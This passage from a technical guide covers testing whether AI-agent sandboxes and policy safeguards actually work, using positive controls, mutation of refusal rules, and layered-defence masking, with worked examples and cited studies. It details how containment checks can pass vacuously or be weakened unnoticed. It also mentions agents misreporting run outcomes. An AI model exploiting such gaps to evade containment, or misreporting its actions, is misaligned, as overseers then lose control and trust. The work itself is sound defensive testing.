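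A cruder alternative to tracing is to delete a statement, rerun the tests and see whether any fail. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, compared the two methods on 30 Java classes. Deletion took a median of 20 seconds, against 273 for the kind of tracing that Schuler and Zeller used. It was also better at locating poorly tested code. The code it flagged had a median mutation score of 0.32, compared with 0.76 for the code that tracing flagged, which was already fairly well tested. A positive control applies deletion to a sandbox by removing the safeguard and checking whether the test fails.

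### Running a positive control

The test should pass on the real sandbox and fail on the same sandbox with the safeguard off. It takes five steps to establish this:

1. Perform the action from outside the sandbox, with no safeguard in the way, and confirm that the target records it. The target is whatever the action is aimed at, such as a server or a file.
2. Run the test with the safeguard on. Keep the test's result, the safeguard's log and the target's record.
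3. Switch off every safeguard that could block this action, and change nothing else.
4. Run the same test again. The action should now reach the target, and the test should fail.
5. Restore the safeguards and run the test a third time. It should pass again. If it doesn't, either a safeguard is still off or something else changed between the runs.

Steps 2 and 4 have four possible combined outcomes:

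| Safeguards on | Safeguards off | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The test can detect the loss of the safeguards, so its pass is evidence. |
| Pass | Pass | The pass is worthless until the team finds out why the test did not fail. |
| Fail | Fail | Either the sandbox really allows the action, or the test fails whatever happens. |
| Fail | Pass | The two settings may be swapped, or the result varies from run to run. Neither result is usable. |

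The target's record helps explain the two doubtful rows in the middle. If the test passes both times and the target recorded the action in the second run, the probe worked and the oracle is reading the wrong signal. If the target recorded nothing in that run, the action never reached it, because the probe is broken or something is still blocking the action. If the test fails both times and the target recorded the action in the first run, the sandbox has a hole. If the target recorded nothing in the first run, the failure is more likely to be a false alarm.

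Step 3 switches off everything that could block the action because a single remaining layer would make a good test look vacuous. This also makes the control a weak check, since it shows only that the test fails when all of its safeguards are removed, which is a much bigger change than loosening one rule.

The other tests need controls too. To check a permitted-action test, the team blocks the action and confirms that the test fails. To check an agent run, the team can do a trial with the safeguards off, in which a script performs a known forbidden action, and see whether the person or program that checks for breaches reports it.

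Hill suggests asking of any check whether it can pass without executing, and whether anybody has shown that it can fail in this run and on this machine. The failure has to be shown in the current run because a control from last month is weak evidence about a probe whose test server went down yesterday.

### Switching safeguards off safely

A positive control deliberately opens a sandbox, so the team has to make sure nothing can go wrong while it is open. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to work inside a second sandbox if possible, and this matters even more here. There is little published guidance on running a weakened sandbox inside an intact one, and most of what follows is ordinary engineering caution.

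The scripted probes don't need an AI model, so none should be involved. The team should also use a disposable copy of the sandbox, with fake credentials and no real data, and delete it afterwards instead of relying on somebody to switch everything back on. Shaw, whose study of an agent-governance system supplied some of the generated test cases described earlier, used a roughly similar setup. Each run started its own private database and policy engine in containers, stand-in servers replaced real tools and destinations, and the test scripts removed the containers at the end.

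Most importantly, the target has to be outside the inner sandbox, so that reaching it counts as a breach, and inside the outer one, so that the breach is harmless. If the probe aims at a real internet address instead, the outer sandbox blocks it, the test passes with the inner safeguards off, and the team wrongly concludes that the probe is broken. On a closed network, the team can give its own listening server whatever address the probe needs, including one that belongs to someone else on the real internet.

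Other safeguards need different targets. A file probe can aim at a marker file with no useful contents, a process probe at a dummy program that only records interference, and a credential probe at a key that grants no access. For file and process safeguards, the outer layer should be a separate virtual machine, because containers on one machine share its kernel and a weakened container may expose the machine it runs on.

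The outer sandbox is also a safeguard, and its tests can also pass even if it doesn't work. The team should test it before turning off the inner safeguards, using the same kind of control and a harmless target one layer further out.

### What a test can watch

Testing researchers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether a program did the right thing. Elaine Weyuker pointed out in the early 1980s that testers usually assume that an oracle, meaning somebody or something that can make this decision, exists, and that the assumption is false for some programs. A 2015 survey by Barr and colleagues treats every real oracle as a partial substitute for an ideal one that always gives the right answer. A specified oracle uses a written specification. A derived oracle uses other evidence, such as the behaviour of an earlier version. An implicit oracle relies on events that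 signal trouble in nearly any program, such as a crash. People also serve as oracles when they judge the output themselves.

In a containment test, the policy usually establishes that the sandbox should refuse, but it is harder to find out whether it did. Hill's script counted any non-zero exit code as a refusal, so it relied on an implicit oracle while it appeared to check a specification. It also reversed that oracle, because a crash counts as a failure in ordinary testing but as a pass in a refusal test like this one.

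An exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, is the easiest signal to check and the easiest to misread. It is much more reliable if the test accepts only the exact error the safeguard produces. Hill's later tests go further and require the exact list of reasons for the refusal, so a refusal for some other reason doesn't count.

The agent's own report of a run should not decide the test result. A model may write that the sandbox denied access when in fact its command had a typo, or report a success that never happened. The report can still help a reviewer find the relevant moment in the logs.

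The safeguard's log is better because it shows which rule applied, but it records only the decision, not whether the action was blocked. The system Shaw tested has an "observe" mode that records a denial but lets the action proceed, so operators can try new rules without interrupting work. In that mode, a test that checks only the decision will pass even though every forbidden action goes ahead.

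An independent listener at the target records the probe's effect. For a network probe, the listener is the receiving server's own log, and for a file probe it is a check of the file from the host. If the listener recorded the forbidden action, the sandbox failed, whatever the other signals show. If it recorded nothing, either the action didn't reach the target or the listener had crashed. The positive control distinguishes these cases by showing that the listener was working.

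A sound rule is to record a pass only if the probe attempted the action, the log shows where the action was refused, and a working listener recorded nothing. If the listener recorded the action, the test fails. Any other combination should count as a third result, inconclusive, which someone has to investigate. Many testing tools offer only pass and fail, and in a suite of refusal tests the unclear cases then tend to be recorded as passes.

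### Comparing related runs

Sometimes testers can't tell from the policy whether a request should be allowed, perhaps because the policy doesn't cover an unusual address format or because two rules conflict. They can still compare runs that should agree. In differential testing, they send the same request to two systems that should behave alike, and any difference means at least one of the systems is wrong. In metamorphic testing, they vary the request. If two spellings refer to the same file, the sandbox should refuse both or allow both, and testers can check this without knowing which response is correct.

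With these comparisons, testers can generate thousands of cases without working out an expected result for each. But they detect only disagreement, so a comparison passes if both systems make the same mistake or both spellings get through.

### One policy at four enforcement points

Shaw measured the value and limits of such comparisons on Oathpost, a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against an operator's policy before the call runs. The check can run inside the agent's own program, in a gateway in front of a tool server, in a web proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. All four query the same decision service, which evaluates the policy with two separately written engines. If the engines report different rule violations for a request, the service returns no decision.

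The test suite sent each case through all four enforcement points and compared the results with those from the agent's own program, the baseline. One recorder captured every query sent to the decision service, and a stand-in target recorded whether the tool had run, so the suite didn't rely on the enforcement points' own reports. In the larger set of 1,546 cases, each run made 1,865 comparisons and found no differences. When an enforcement point could not handle a case, the suite reported this with a reason and never counted it as agreement.

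To test whether the suite would detect a fault, Shaw took the smaller set of hand-written cases and injected ten kinds of fault into each of the three enforcement points other than the baseline, one kind per run, for a total of 30 runs. The suite flagged nothing in a control run with no fault. Not every fault can show up in every case (dropping the destination changes nothing if the call has none), so Shaw counted only the 2,660 pairs of case and fault in which something observable could change, and the suite flagged all of them.

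This is less impressive than it sounds, because 1,836 of those pairs came from six faults that corrupt a reported result. The suite compares that result directly, so Shaw says it had to catch them. The other 824 pairs are more informative. In 217 of them, the enforcement point dropped the call's arguments before asking for a decision. Comparing outcomes caught 120 of these. In the other 97, no applicable rule depended on the arguments, so the outcome was the same without them, and the suite caught the fault only because it also compared the recorded question with the original call. When the fault dropped the destination instead, comparing outcomes caught 46 of 131 cases, and comparing the question with the call caught all of them. In the cases where the outcome didn't change, a suite that checked only decisions would have passed the damaged system until somebody wrote a rule that needed the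 missing information.

Shaw also made 149 mutants of the code at the enforcement points, each with one small change. The suite detected 76, most of them because the altered code produced a request that the decision service rejected. The other 73 survived. Some are equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, and many are in code that the tests never run, but at least two kinds expose real gaps in the suite. In one, the code no longer passes along whose authority the agent is acting under, and none of the hand-written cases detects this.

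The 350 mutants of the policy engines show what a cross-check between two engines can miss:

| Code changed | Mutants | Engines disagreed | Noticed in another way | Caught only by a written expected result | Survived | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engine (Open Policy Agent) | 179 | 121 | 7 | 0 | 45 | 6 |
| Second engine (Python) | 63 | 56 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Code that both engines use | 108 | 51 | 13 | 5 | 38 | 1 |
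| Total | 350 | 228 | 24 | 5 | 86 | 7 |

A fault in shared code can change both engines' answers in the same way, and then they still agree. The escape is only partial, since 51 of the 108 shared-code mutants did make the engines disagree. But 38 survived every case, and the five that the suite caught only by a written expected result would have escaped any amount of comparison. Somebody had to decide in advance what the right answer was. (The survivors again include an unknown number of equivalent mutants. Shaw judges that most of those in the first engine are equivalent.)

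The 1,360 generated cases had no expected results, and they raised the number of engine mutants that the suite detected only from 243 to 249. They were more useful for exposing the defect with very large numbers described earlier, where the hook never consulted the decision service. In one configuration, the hook refused the call anyway and left no record of a decision. In the other, which was the default, it didn't stop the call and only added one to a counter of missing records. A containment test in the stricter configuration would have passed because the call was refused, although nothing had checked the call against the policy. Shaw confirmed the defect by counting how often the hook consulted a stand-in decision service that would have denied every request, and found that it never did.

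The study also found that rules in the policy itself can be vacuous. If a call arrives without a destination, Oathpost treats a rule that restricts destinations as not applicable and allows the call. If a gateway never supplies destinations, such a rule gives the operator no control over where calls go.

These results come from one system, and one person built the system, the tests and the faults. The perfect detection rate shows that the suite catches the faults its author had in mind. The requests were synthetic, and no real coding agent took part. Shaw sorted the surviving mutants by reading the code and did not prove that the classifications were correct. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about other systems. The mechanisms should carry over more widely, because any enforcement point can lose information before it requests a decision, and any two checks that share code can contain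 the same mistake.

### The invented suite: six probes that could not fail

The team that runs the invented sandbox builds a copy of it inside a closed virtual machine, with a harmless target for each of the 45 probes. It runs every probe with the safeguards on and then with them off. With the safeguards off, 39 probes fail, as they should, and six still pass. The targets record the action for four of those six, so those four probes perform the action but read the wrong signal. The other two never perform it.

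| Probe | What happened with the safeguards off | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read another program's memory | A program that the probe needs was missing, so it made no attempt | Supply the program with the probe |
| Connect to the test server by name | The server's name had changed, so the probe stopped at the lookup | Use the server's address |
| Send data to an outside server (two probes on different rules) | The data arrived, but no reply came back and the probe counted the timeout as a refusal | Read the server's record |
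| Write to a folder on the host | The write succeeded, but the script returned the error code of a later clean-up step | Check the folder from the host |
| Use a forbidden tool | The tool ran, but the oracle searched the output for "denied", which appears in the probe's own title | Read the tool's record |

The memory probe already looked doubtful in the coverage log because it was the only probe that triggered no rule. The log showed no sign of a problem with the other five, because their name lookups were themselves forbidden connections when the safeguards were on. The filter refused each lookup, and the log recorded that the probe had triggered a network rule.

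After the repairs, all 45 probes pass with the safeguards on and fail with them off. Coverage is still 34 of 40 because five of the repaired probes trigger the same refusal points as before, and the memory probe adds no new one. It now makes a real attempt, but a rule that hides outside programs from the sandbox blocks it first, and another probe already covered that rule.

The repairs were still important because each of the four probes that read the wrong signal was the only one for its refusal point. Before the repairs, the suite reached 34 refusal points, but only 30 had a probe that would have failed if the safeguards had disappeared.

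## Weakening the safeguards one at a time and counting what the tests notice

A positive control removes every safeguard that could block an action, but a sandbox can also weaken in smaller steps. An administrator may delete one rule, widen one range of addresses, or change what a filter does when it crashes. In mutation testing, the team deliberately makes one such change in each copy of the sandbox, then counts how many of these mutants the suite kills, meaning that at least one test fails.

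### The procedure

The team should run the mutants in the same closed virtual machine as the positive controls. No AI model should run there, so the team skips the agent runs and uses only the scripted tests.

1. Run the scripted tests on the unmodified sandbox. Continue only if they all pass.
2. Take a fresh copy of the sandbox and make exactly one weakening.
3. Read back the rules in effect, to confirm that the weakening is in place and that nothing else changed.
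4. Run the tests. Keep their results, the safeguards' logs and the targets' records.
5. Record the mutant as killed if a test failed because of the weakening, and as surviving if every test passed. If the mutant did not start or a test was inconclusive, record that separately and investigate.
6. Discard the copy and return to step 2 with the next weakening.
7. After the last mutant, run the tests on the unmodified sandbox again. They should all pass.

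Step 5 includes finding the cause of the failure because an edit can break a system instead of weakening it. Of the 76 mutants of enforcement-point code that Shaw's suite detected, 55 produced no decision. Only 13 changed a decision, a rule's verdict or what happened to the call, and the suite detected the other eight only by comparing records. A sandbox that stops working is easy to detect, so detecting that kind of failure is poor evidence that the tests would detect a weakening that leaves it running. If the permitted-action tests fail too, the edit has probably broken the sandbox.

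The score is

mutation score = K / (M − E)

where K is the number of mutants killed, M is the number made, and E is the number excluded for a stated reason.

The main drawback is time, since every mutant needs its own run of the tests. Shaw's 149 mutants of enforcement-point code took 3.7 hours of machine time. A large campaign can take days, according to *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch* (2025), a guide from Trail of Bits, a security company that uses the method in audits of blockchain software. The company suggests ranking the mutants, because if the tests still pass when a line is removed, they will probably also pass after a smaller change to that line, so the smaller changes can wait.

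The reasoning is stronger for a refusal rule, because any action that gets through a loosened rule would also get through if the rule were missing. So if the suite still passes with the rule deleted, it will also pass with the rule loosened. But a suite that fails when the rule is deleted may still pass when it is only loosened.

A surviving mutant can also point to a weakness in the real system. When Trail of Bits audited a financial protocol called Arkis, deleting a line that copied a user-supplied amount made no test fail. The engineers investigated and found that the function never checked that amount, which could have let an attacker drain funds. So before writing a test to kill a surviving mutant, the team should read the safeguard and check that it works.

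### Changing the sandbox, not the agent

Researchers also mutate agents to test whether a suite detects a worse one. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, kept the test environment unchanged and damaged a simulated airline's customer-service agent in seven ways, such as removing one of its tools or cutting its instructions short. Because language models vary from run to run, a single failed test proved little, so Yadav counted a defect as detected only if the suite's pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and a 95% confidence interval for the fall excluded zero. By that standard, 50 hand-written tasks detected none of the seven defects, and 90 generated scenarios detected one.

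The pass rate did not reveal even a complete breakage. Without its cancellation tool, the agent failed all three hand-written tasks that needed the tool and that it had previously passed. Yet its total rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because its results on other tasks changed between runs. Yadav points out that the baseline results limited what the suite could detect. A defect that can affect only b previously passed tasks can lower the pass rate of a suite of N tasks by at most b/N. Here that is 3/50, or six percentage points, which is below the threshold.

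If the team instead mutates the sandbox and uses scripted probes that give the same result every time, one failure is enough to kill a mutant. But the b/N limit still matters to anyone who judges a containment suite by its pass rate. If a deleted rule makes one test in 60 fail, the pass rate is still 98%, and a team that requires 95% would accept the weakened sandbox.

### Kinds of weakening

Six kinds cover much of what can go wrong with a safeguard, and they call for different tests:

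| Weakening | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a whole safeguard | The network filter does not start | Almost any probe of that safeguard |
| Delete one refusal | One of the filter's rules is missing | A probe that triggers that rule |
| Widen an allow-list | A permitted range includes extra addresses | A probe of an address just outside the intended range |
| Reverse a default | The filter allows anything that no rule mentions | A probe of something that no rule mentions |
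| Fail open on error | Actions go ahead while the filter is down | A probe that runs after the team stops the filter |
| Drop a log entry | The sandbox refuses an action without recording it | A test that reads the log |

Most of these changes have precedents in research on access control. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) credits Evan Martin and his colleagues with first using mutation to test access-control policies. In *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007), Martin and Xie defined 11 mutation operators, each of which makes one kind of change wherever it fits. Some make a rule apply to every request or to none. Making a prohibition apply to no requests has the same effect as deleting a refusal. Another changes a rule's "deny" to "permit" or the reverse.

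Two more operators change how a policy settles conflicts between its rules. Martin and Xie give the example of a policy that follows the first matching rule and ends with a rule that permits everything. Changing the setting so that any "permit" wins makes the policy permit every request, although its rules are unchanged. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) adds an operator for testing the default rule, which applies when no other rule matches.

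The same experiments show how much a coverage figure can leave out. For one small policy, Martin and Xie generated 50 random requests, which triggered every rule and killed 32 of 64 mutants. They then cut the set to two requests that still triggered every rule, and these killed only 20. For a larger policy from a real document repository, six requests triggered 92% of the rules and killed 10 of 157 mutants. (These totals may include mutants that no request could kill.)

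Weakenings can also add permissions. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn written rules into an access-control graph, which a verifier then checks. One of its eight mutation operators removes a permission from the graph, and another adds a permission that nothing in the written rules supports. The mutants exposed a gap in the verifier that its developers had missed. A sandbox team could likewise add an unwanted entry to an allow-list.

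If a safeguard is ordinary program code, the simplest mutation is to delete a statement. Hill, whose evidence verifier supplied the earlier examples of vacuous passes, credits this mutation to Untch. Hill also cites Niedermayr and colleagues, who delete the whole body of a method (a named block of code) to find pseudo-tested methods, which the tests run but whose removal makes no test fail. Hill reports that Maton and colleagues did the same with single statements and found 722 pseudo-tested ones in 27 Java projects. Of these, 48% were outside any pseudo-tested method, so deleting whole methods would have missed them. Switching off whole safeguards can miss untested code in the same way, which is a good reason to delete individual refusals as well.

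General-purpose mutation tools mostly change arithmetic, comparisons and function calls, and few of these changes open a security hole. In *Towards Security-aware Mutation Testing* (2017), Loise, Devroey and colleagues designed 15 operators to introduce security holes, such as by removing the check on a host's name or replacing an input filter with one that accepts everything. A standard tool made 5,486 mutants from 33 classes of a medical-records application, and a program that scans code for security bugs found new vulnerabilities in two of them. The security operators introduced 62 vulnerabilities in the same application.

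The comparison favours the new operators, because Loise and colleagues chose those 33 classes after their operators had produced vulnerabilities in them. They had also modelled most of the operators on bug patterns from the same scanner. Still, 2 in 5,486 is so low that a team probably should not rely on a standard tool to weaken its safeguards.

### Mutants that no test can kill

Equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, lower the score without revealing a gap in the suite. In one of Martin and Xie's policies, two parts were identical and each held a single rule, so removing either rule changed nothing.

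Software can sometimes determine whether a mutated access-control policy is equivalent to the original. Martin and Xie used Margrave, a tool that compares two policies by looking for a request that produces different decisions. If no such request exists, the policies are equivalent. However, Margrave could not handle some of their mutants, including those that changed a rule's conditions. For ordinary code, the problem is generally intractable, and people usually have to read the code and decide.

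Reading the code is error-prone because two edits can look alike and have different effects. In one of the two policy engines that Shaw mutated, 21 of the 45 survivors had lost a check that the caller had a known role. In many rules, a later line already failed for an unknown role, so the check was redundant. In a few others, the mutant would report an extra violation if a caller with an unknown role also broke that rule. These mutants survived because no test combined the two conditions. If Shaw had classified all 21 as equivalent because they looked alike, the results would have missed this gap in the tests.

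A team should therefore exclude a mutant only if somebody can explain why no action could reveal the change, not merely because nobody has found one. A mutant that goes unnoticed only because a second safeguard blocks the same action is masked, not equivalent, since the lost layer would matter if the second safeguard failed.

Language models can help write mutants. Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) describe a family of tools that use models trained on code to produce changes resembling a programmer's own work, and they studied how closely such mutants imitate real vulnerabilities. Hill reports that Delcourt and colleagues (2026) used language models in 6 of their 11 operators for inserting mistakes into software design diagrams. Each operator produced a short description of the mistake it inserted, which the researchers compared with the problems an AI reviewer reported.

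A model could also help to screen surviving mutants. If it proposes a probe that should distinguish a mutant from the original, the team can run the probe to check. If it concludes that no such probe exists, the team can't confirm that by running tests, so a person should check the reasoning before anyone excludes the mutant.

### Deleting a verifier's refusals

Hill applied the procedure to almost every refusal in the evidence verifier, which is not a sandbox but has a similar structure, with many separate checks that can each reject something. The verifier adds a reason to a list whenever a check fails, and accepts the submitted results only if the list stays empty. Hill counted each statement that adds a reason as one refusal and found 112. A script then deleted these statements one at a time. The script counted a deletion as caught if the ordinary tests failed, if the verifier stopped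 accepting a valid set of results, or if the verifier stopped refusing any of the 16 tampered sets.

| Stage | Refusals scored | Deletions caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 112 | 37 | 33% |
| After fixing four known bugs | 119 | 39 | 33% |
| After adding one test per surviving refusal | 119 | 112 | 94% |
| Later version with more refusals | 143 | 143 | 100% |

At the start, deleting any one of 75 refusals made no test fail. Hill had created the 16 tampered sets to prove that the verifier could refuse, but by themselves they caught only 10 of the 112 deletions.

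The 16 tampered sets could never have caught more than 16 deleted refusals, because each set can catch at most one. Deleting a refusal lets a set through only if no other refusal would also stop it. The same limit applies to a containment suite whose probes each try one action and report only whether the sandbox blocked it. To catch every deletion, such a suite needs at least as many probes as refusal points.

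The second row shows the results after a typical response to a security audit. Hill had found four ways to get false results accepted, fixed them all, and added a tampered set for each. The fixes introduced seven new refusals, and the tests caught the deletion of only two of them. Of the original 112 refusals, the tests caught the deletion of 37, the same number as before. The fixes were worth making because they closed four real holes, but they did not improve the tests of the other refusals.

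Hill then wrote a test for each of the 75 refusals that had survived, and made each one check for the exact list of reasons. This raised the count to 112 of 119. Hill admits that much of the gain was inevitable, because a test designed to fail when a particular refusal disappears will fail when a script deletes it. The work also showed that nearly all the refusals could be triggered, which nobody had known before. The exceptions were two statements that no submission could reach, and Hill removed one and excluded the other.

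The score also helped check later changes. Across 11 different measured values, it fell four times, always because Hill had added refusals without testing them all. The number of deletions caught never fell. Hill added a minimum score to the automatic checks on every change. On its first real run, that check rejected a version whose tests caught only 123 of 133 deletions, partly because Hill had added a comparison without a test.

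An outside engineer found that even the version that scored 143 out of 143 wrongly accepted a set of results in which one of the evidence files was actually stored elsewhere on the machine. Hill calls this a vacuous pass rather than a forgery, because a verifier on a machine without that file would refuse the set. Nobody had written a refusal for this case, so the script had nothing to delete. One of the four earlier bugs had gone undetected for the same reason. A sandbox with a missing rule can also get a perfect score this way.

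One person wrote the verifier, the tests, the scripts and the paper, so the 33% score can't be used to predict how another suite would do. The arithmetic of the tampered sets and the effect of missing refusals should apply to other suites, because they don't depend on what the program is for.

### Seven measurements that measured nothing

During the study, Hill's own tools reported success seven times without doing their work. Four of the failures were in tools designed to detect exactly that problem. Each of them suggests a precaution for a team that mutates a sandbox:

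| What happened to Hill | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The verifier never started, and a script counted 16 refusals | Require the expected reason for a refusal, not just an error |
| Months later, a wrong path had the same effect | Include permitted actions in every run |
| An edit failed because of a wrong filename, and the script tested the unmodified version | Read back the rules after each weakening |
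| A trial attack ran against an out-of-date copy of the code | Record the sandbox's version with every result |
| The tests were already failing, and all 119 deletions counted as caught | Require a passing baseline |
| A search-and-replace matched nothing, so the paper's abstract kept its old numbers | Use an editing tool that reports an error if it changes nothing |
| A setting pointed to a missing folder, and six tests skipped themselves | Compare the number of tests run with the number expected |

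The failing baseline was the most dangerous of these because it produced a perfect score. One of Hill's new refusals had correctly rejected two real sets of results, but two tests still required the verifier to accept them, so those tests failed before the script deleted anything. The script counted any failure as a catch and reported 119 out of 119. It now starts only if every test passes.

### Five out of five

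A team can also get a perfect score by making very few mutants. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested a governance layer that sits between an agent and the outside services it uses. They sent scripted requests, with no AI model, and ran 43 test cases, all of which passed on the unmodified software. They then disabled five protective mechanisms, one at a time:

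| Mechanism disabled | Test cases that failed, of 43 |
|---|---|
| Check that a service is eligible for the request | 15 |
| Check that the action is authorised | 4 |
| Protection against repeating an action whose outcome is unknown | 3 |
| Removal of data that a service should not receive | 2 |
| Memory of requests already completed | 2 |

The suite killed all five mutants, and every failure came from a test's own check rather than a crash. But Waghmare and Sufi say that five mutants are too few to establish adequacy. For example, the eligibility check combines seven conditions, including whether the service has an active contract and whether it may handle that class of data. One mutant removed all seven at once, so the 15 resulting failures don't show whether the suite would detect the loss of any single condition.

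Hill's verifier would have looked just as good by this method. If Hill had switched off all 112 refusals together, the tests would have failed and the score would have been one out of one. Disabling a whole mechanism is still a sensible first check, because a suite that doesn't detect that is seriously inadequate.

Waghmare and Sufi also published the result of every test case on every mutant. A containment team should keep the same record, because it shows which tests never kill a mutant and which mutants only one test kills.

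### Keeping the denominator honest

The score can rise even if the tests have not improved. Hill demonstrated this by moving four of the verifier's refusals into one shared function. The verifier behaved as before and every test gave the same result, but the script now found 140 refusals to score instead of 143. The four checks now shared one statement, so deleting it broke all four and was easy for the tests to catch. A minimum score would not have flagged the change. Hill's script now contains the expected number of refusals and stops if it finds a different number.

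The count left out six places where the verifier rejects something, because they use a different kind of statement that the script never deleted. A sandbox team could miss refusals in the same way if it generates mutants from one type of configuration file while other refusals are in program code.

A few rules make the figure harder to distort:

- Settle the list of mutants before the first run, and explain any later change in its length.
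- Write down the reason for each exclusion so that somebody else can check it, and review the reasons whenever the sandbox changes.
- Count a survivor against the suite until somebody has explained it. Shaw did this with the policy-engine mutants and describes the resulting survival rate, 25%, as an upper limit on the share of faults missed.
- Report the mutants that gave no result.
- Give a separate score for each kind of weakening, because easy ones can hide a poor result on the others.
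- Publish the counts along with the percentage.

Even a carefully calculated score measures only how many of the listed weakenings the tests notice, and it may not predict how well the tests catch real faults.

### The invented suite: 24 of 40

The team that runs the invented sandbox makes 40 mutants of it, each with one refusal point deleted. It runs the 45 repaired probes and the five permitted-action tests on every mutant. The suite detects the deletion in 24 of them.

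| Safeguard group | Mutants | Killed | Never triggered | Masked | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 14 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Files | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Processes | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Credentials | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The six that the probes never triggered are the gaps that the coverage measurement found. In the eight masked cases, a probe tries the action, but another safeguard blocks it once the first refusal is gone. The probe still passes because it accepts a refusal from any safeguard.

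The two equivalent mutants each delete a rule that forbids a particular tool. The same safeguard also refuses every tool outside a fixed set, and neither tool is in that set. The error message and log entry are the same with or without the rule, so no test can detect that it is missing. The team excludes both mutants and writes down the reason, which will stop being true if somebody adds either tool to the set.

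The score is therefore 24 / (40 − 2), or 63%. If the team had skipped the positive controls, the four probes that read the wrong signal would have passed on their mutants as well. The suite would then have killed only 20 mutants, for a score of 20 / 38, or 53%. Coverage would have been 85% either way.

The team then writes a test for each refusal point that the suite never triggered. One simple probe connects over IPv6, and another tries to read a fake key from an environment variable. To test the rule about neighbouring sandboxes, the team starts a second sandbox on the same machine. Another test starts a program and checks from the host whether it is still running after the task ends.

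The last two need more care because a different rule blocked the earlier attempts. The new permissions probe uses a protected file that the other file rule does not cover, and the new memory probe targets a dummy program that the sandbox leaves visible.

All six tests pass on the real sandbox and fail in their positive controls, and each kills its mutant. The suite now has 66 tests, triggers all 40 refusal points and kills 30 of the 40 mutants, or 79% of the 38 left after the two exclusions. As with Hill's 75 tests, the score was bound to rise because the team wrote each test to kill a particular mutant. The team also learned that six previously untested refusals work.

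All 40 mutants delete a refusal completely. The suite may still miss a rule that somebody has only loosened, so the next batch should widen the address ranges and the permitted folders. More probes of the same kind won't kill the eight masked mutants, because the second safeguard will block those probes too.

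## Testing safeguards that back each other up

Eight of the invented sandbox's mutants survived through masking, because a backup safeguard blocked the same action. Designers often add such backups so that one mistake doesn't let an agent out, a practice called defence in depth. But an end-to-end test tries a forbidden action and checks only that nothing got through, so it gives the same result whether one layer works or several do.

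Suppose three layers block connections to unlisted addresses: a filter in the sandbox, a firewall on the host machine and a router at the edge of the network. Somebody deletes the filter's rule in January, and an update resets the firewall in March. A test that tries to connect to an unlisted address still passes after each change, because a remaining layer blocks the connection. By March the router is the only protection left, but the test results are the same as when all three layers worked. The test will fail only after the router fails too, when the agent can already reach unlisted addresses.

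Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises a 1997 account by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen of how industrial accidents can develop in this way. Under constant pressure to save money and effort, people take small shortcuts. Where defences are redundant, a single violation has no visible effect, so the protection wears away until some normal variation causes an accident.

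### Four settings for three layers

Aviation engineers deal with a similar problem inside single lines of code, using the modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) criterion mentioned earlier. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for level A software, the most critical class. Under the standard's definition, testers show a condition's effect by changing only that condition.

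To apply this to layers, write

refused = A or B or C

where A is true if the filter blocks the action, B if the firewall does and C if the router does. An "or" is true as soon as one of its parts is true, so any true part hides the others. Hayhurst and colleagues call this masking too. The table shows what happens to a forbidden action in five settings, first when all three layers are sound and then when one of them has lost its rule.

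| Layers switched on | All sound | A weakened | B weakened | C weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A alone | Refused | **Allowed** | Refused | Refused |
| B alone | Refused | Refused | **Allowed** | Refused |
| C alone | Refused | Refused | Refused | **Allowed** |

The usual test covers only the first row, where every result is the same, so all three weakenings survive. A positive control adds the second row, which doesn't distinguish them either. Hayhurst and colleagues similarly point out that one test with both conditions true and one with both false can't distinguish "A or B" from "A" alone, or even from "A and B". A sandbox that worked like "A and B" would refuse an action only if both layers rejected it.

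Weakening a layer changes the result only in the row where that layer works alone. MC/DC therefore requires four settings: all layers off, then each layer on by itself. Fewer settings aren't enough, because each layer can affect the result only while the other two are off. Without the all-off setting for comparison, a probe that never attempted anything would seem to show that all three layers work.

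In general, n layers need n + 1 settings, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Three layers need 4 settings instead of 8, and ten need 11 instead of 1,024. Hayhurst and colleagues report that flight software has contained expressions with more than 36 conditions. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, while MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests.

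The team should also keep the ordinary test with every safeguard on, since that is how the agent will run in practice. Tests with any safeguard off should run in the closed virtual machine used for positive controls.

A method that takes less work is to leave every layer on and check in the log that the expected layer blocked the action. If somebody deletes the filter's rule, the firewall blocks the action instead and the test fails. This works for the first layer that an action meets, but the layers behind it never receive the action and remain untested. A filter left in the "observe" mode described earlier would log a refusal but pass the request on to the firewall, which would block it. The test would pass, and only testing the filter alone would expose the mistake. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a paper on policy enforcement for agents, describes a check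 that attributes each restriction to the tier of policy that imposed it and verifies that the policy changed what happened.

Sometimes a team can't switch off one layer without affecting another. Hayhurst and colleagues note that changing one condition at a time is impossible when conditions are strongly coupled, for instance when the same condition appears twice in an expression. In a sandbox, a filter and a firewall are coupled in this way if they read the same allow-list. One wrong entry opens both, so neither backs up the other against that mistake.

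### Testing the whole and testing the parts

In 1986, Elaine Weyuker proposed axioms that any reasonable adequacy criterion should satisfy. Two of them concern programs built from parts, and Rosenblum's *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* (1997) quotes both in full.

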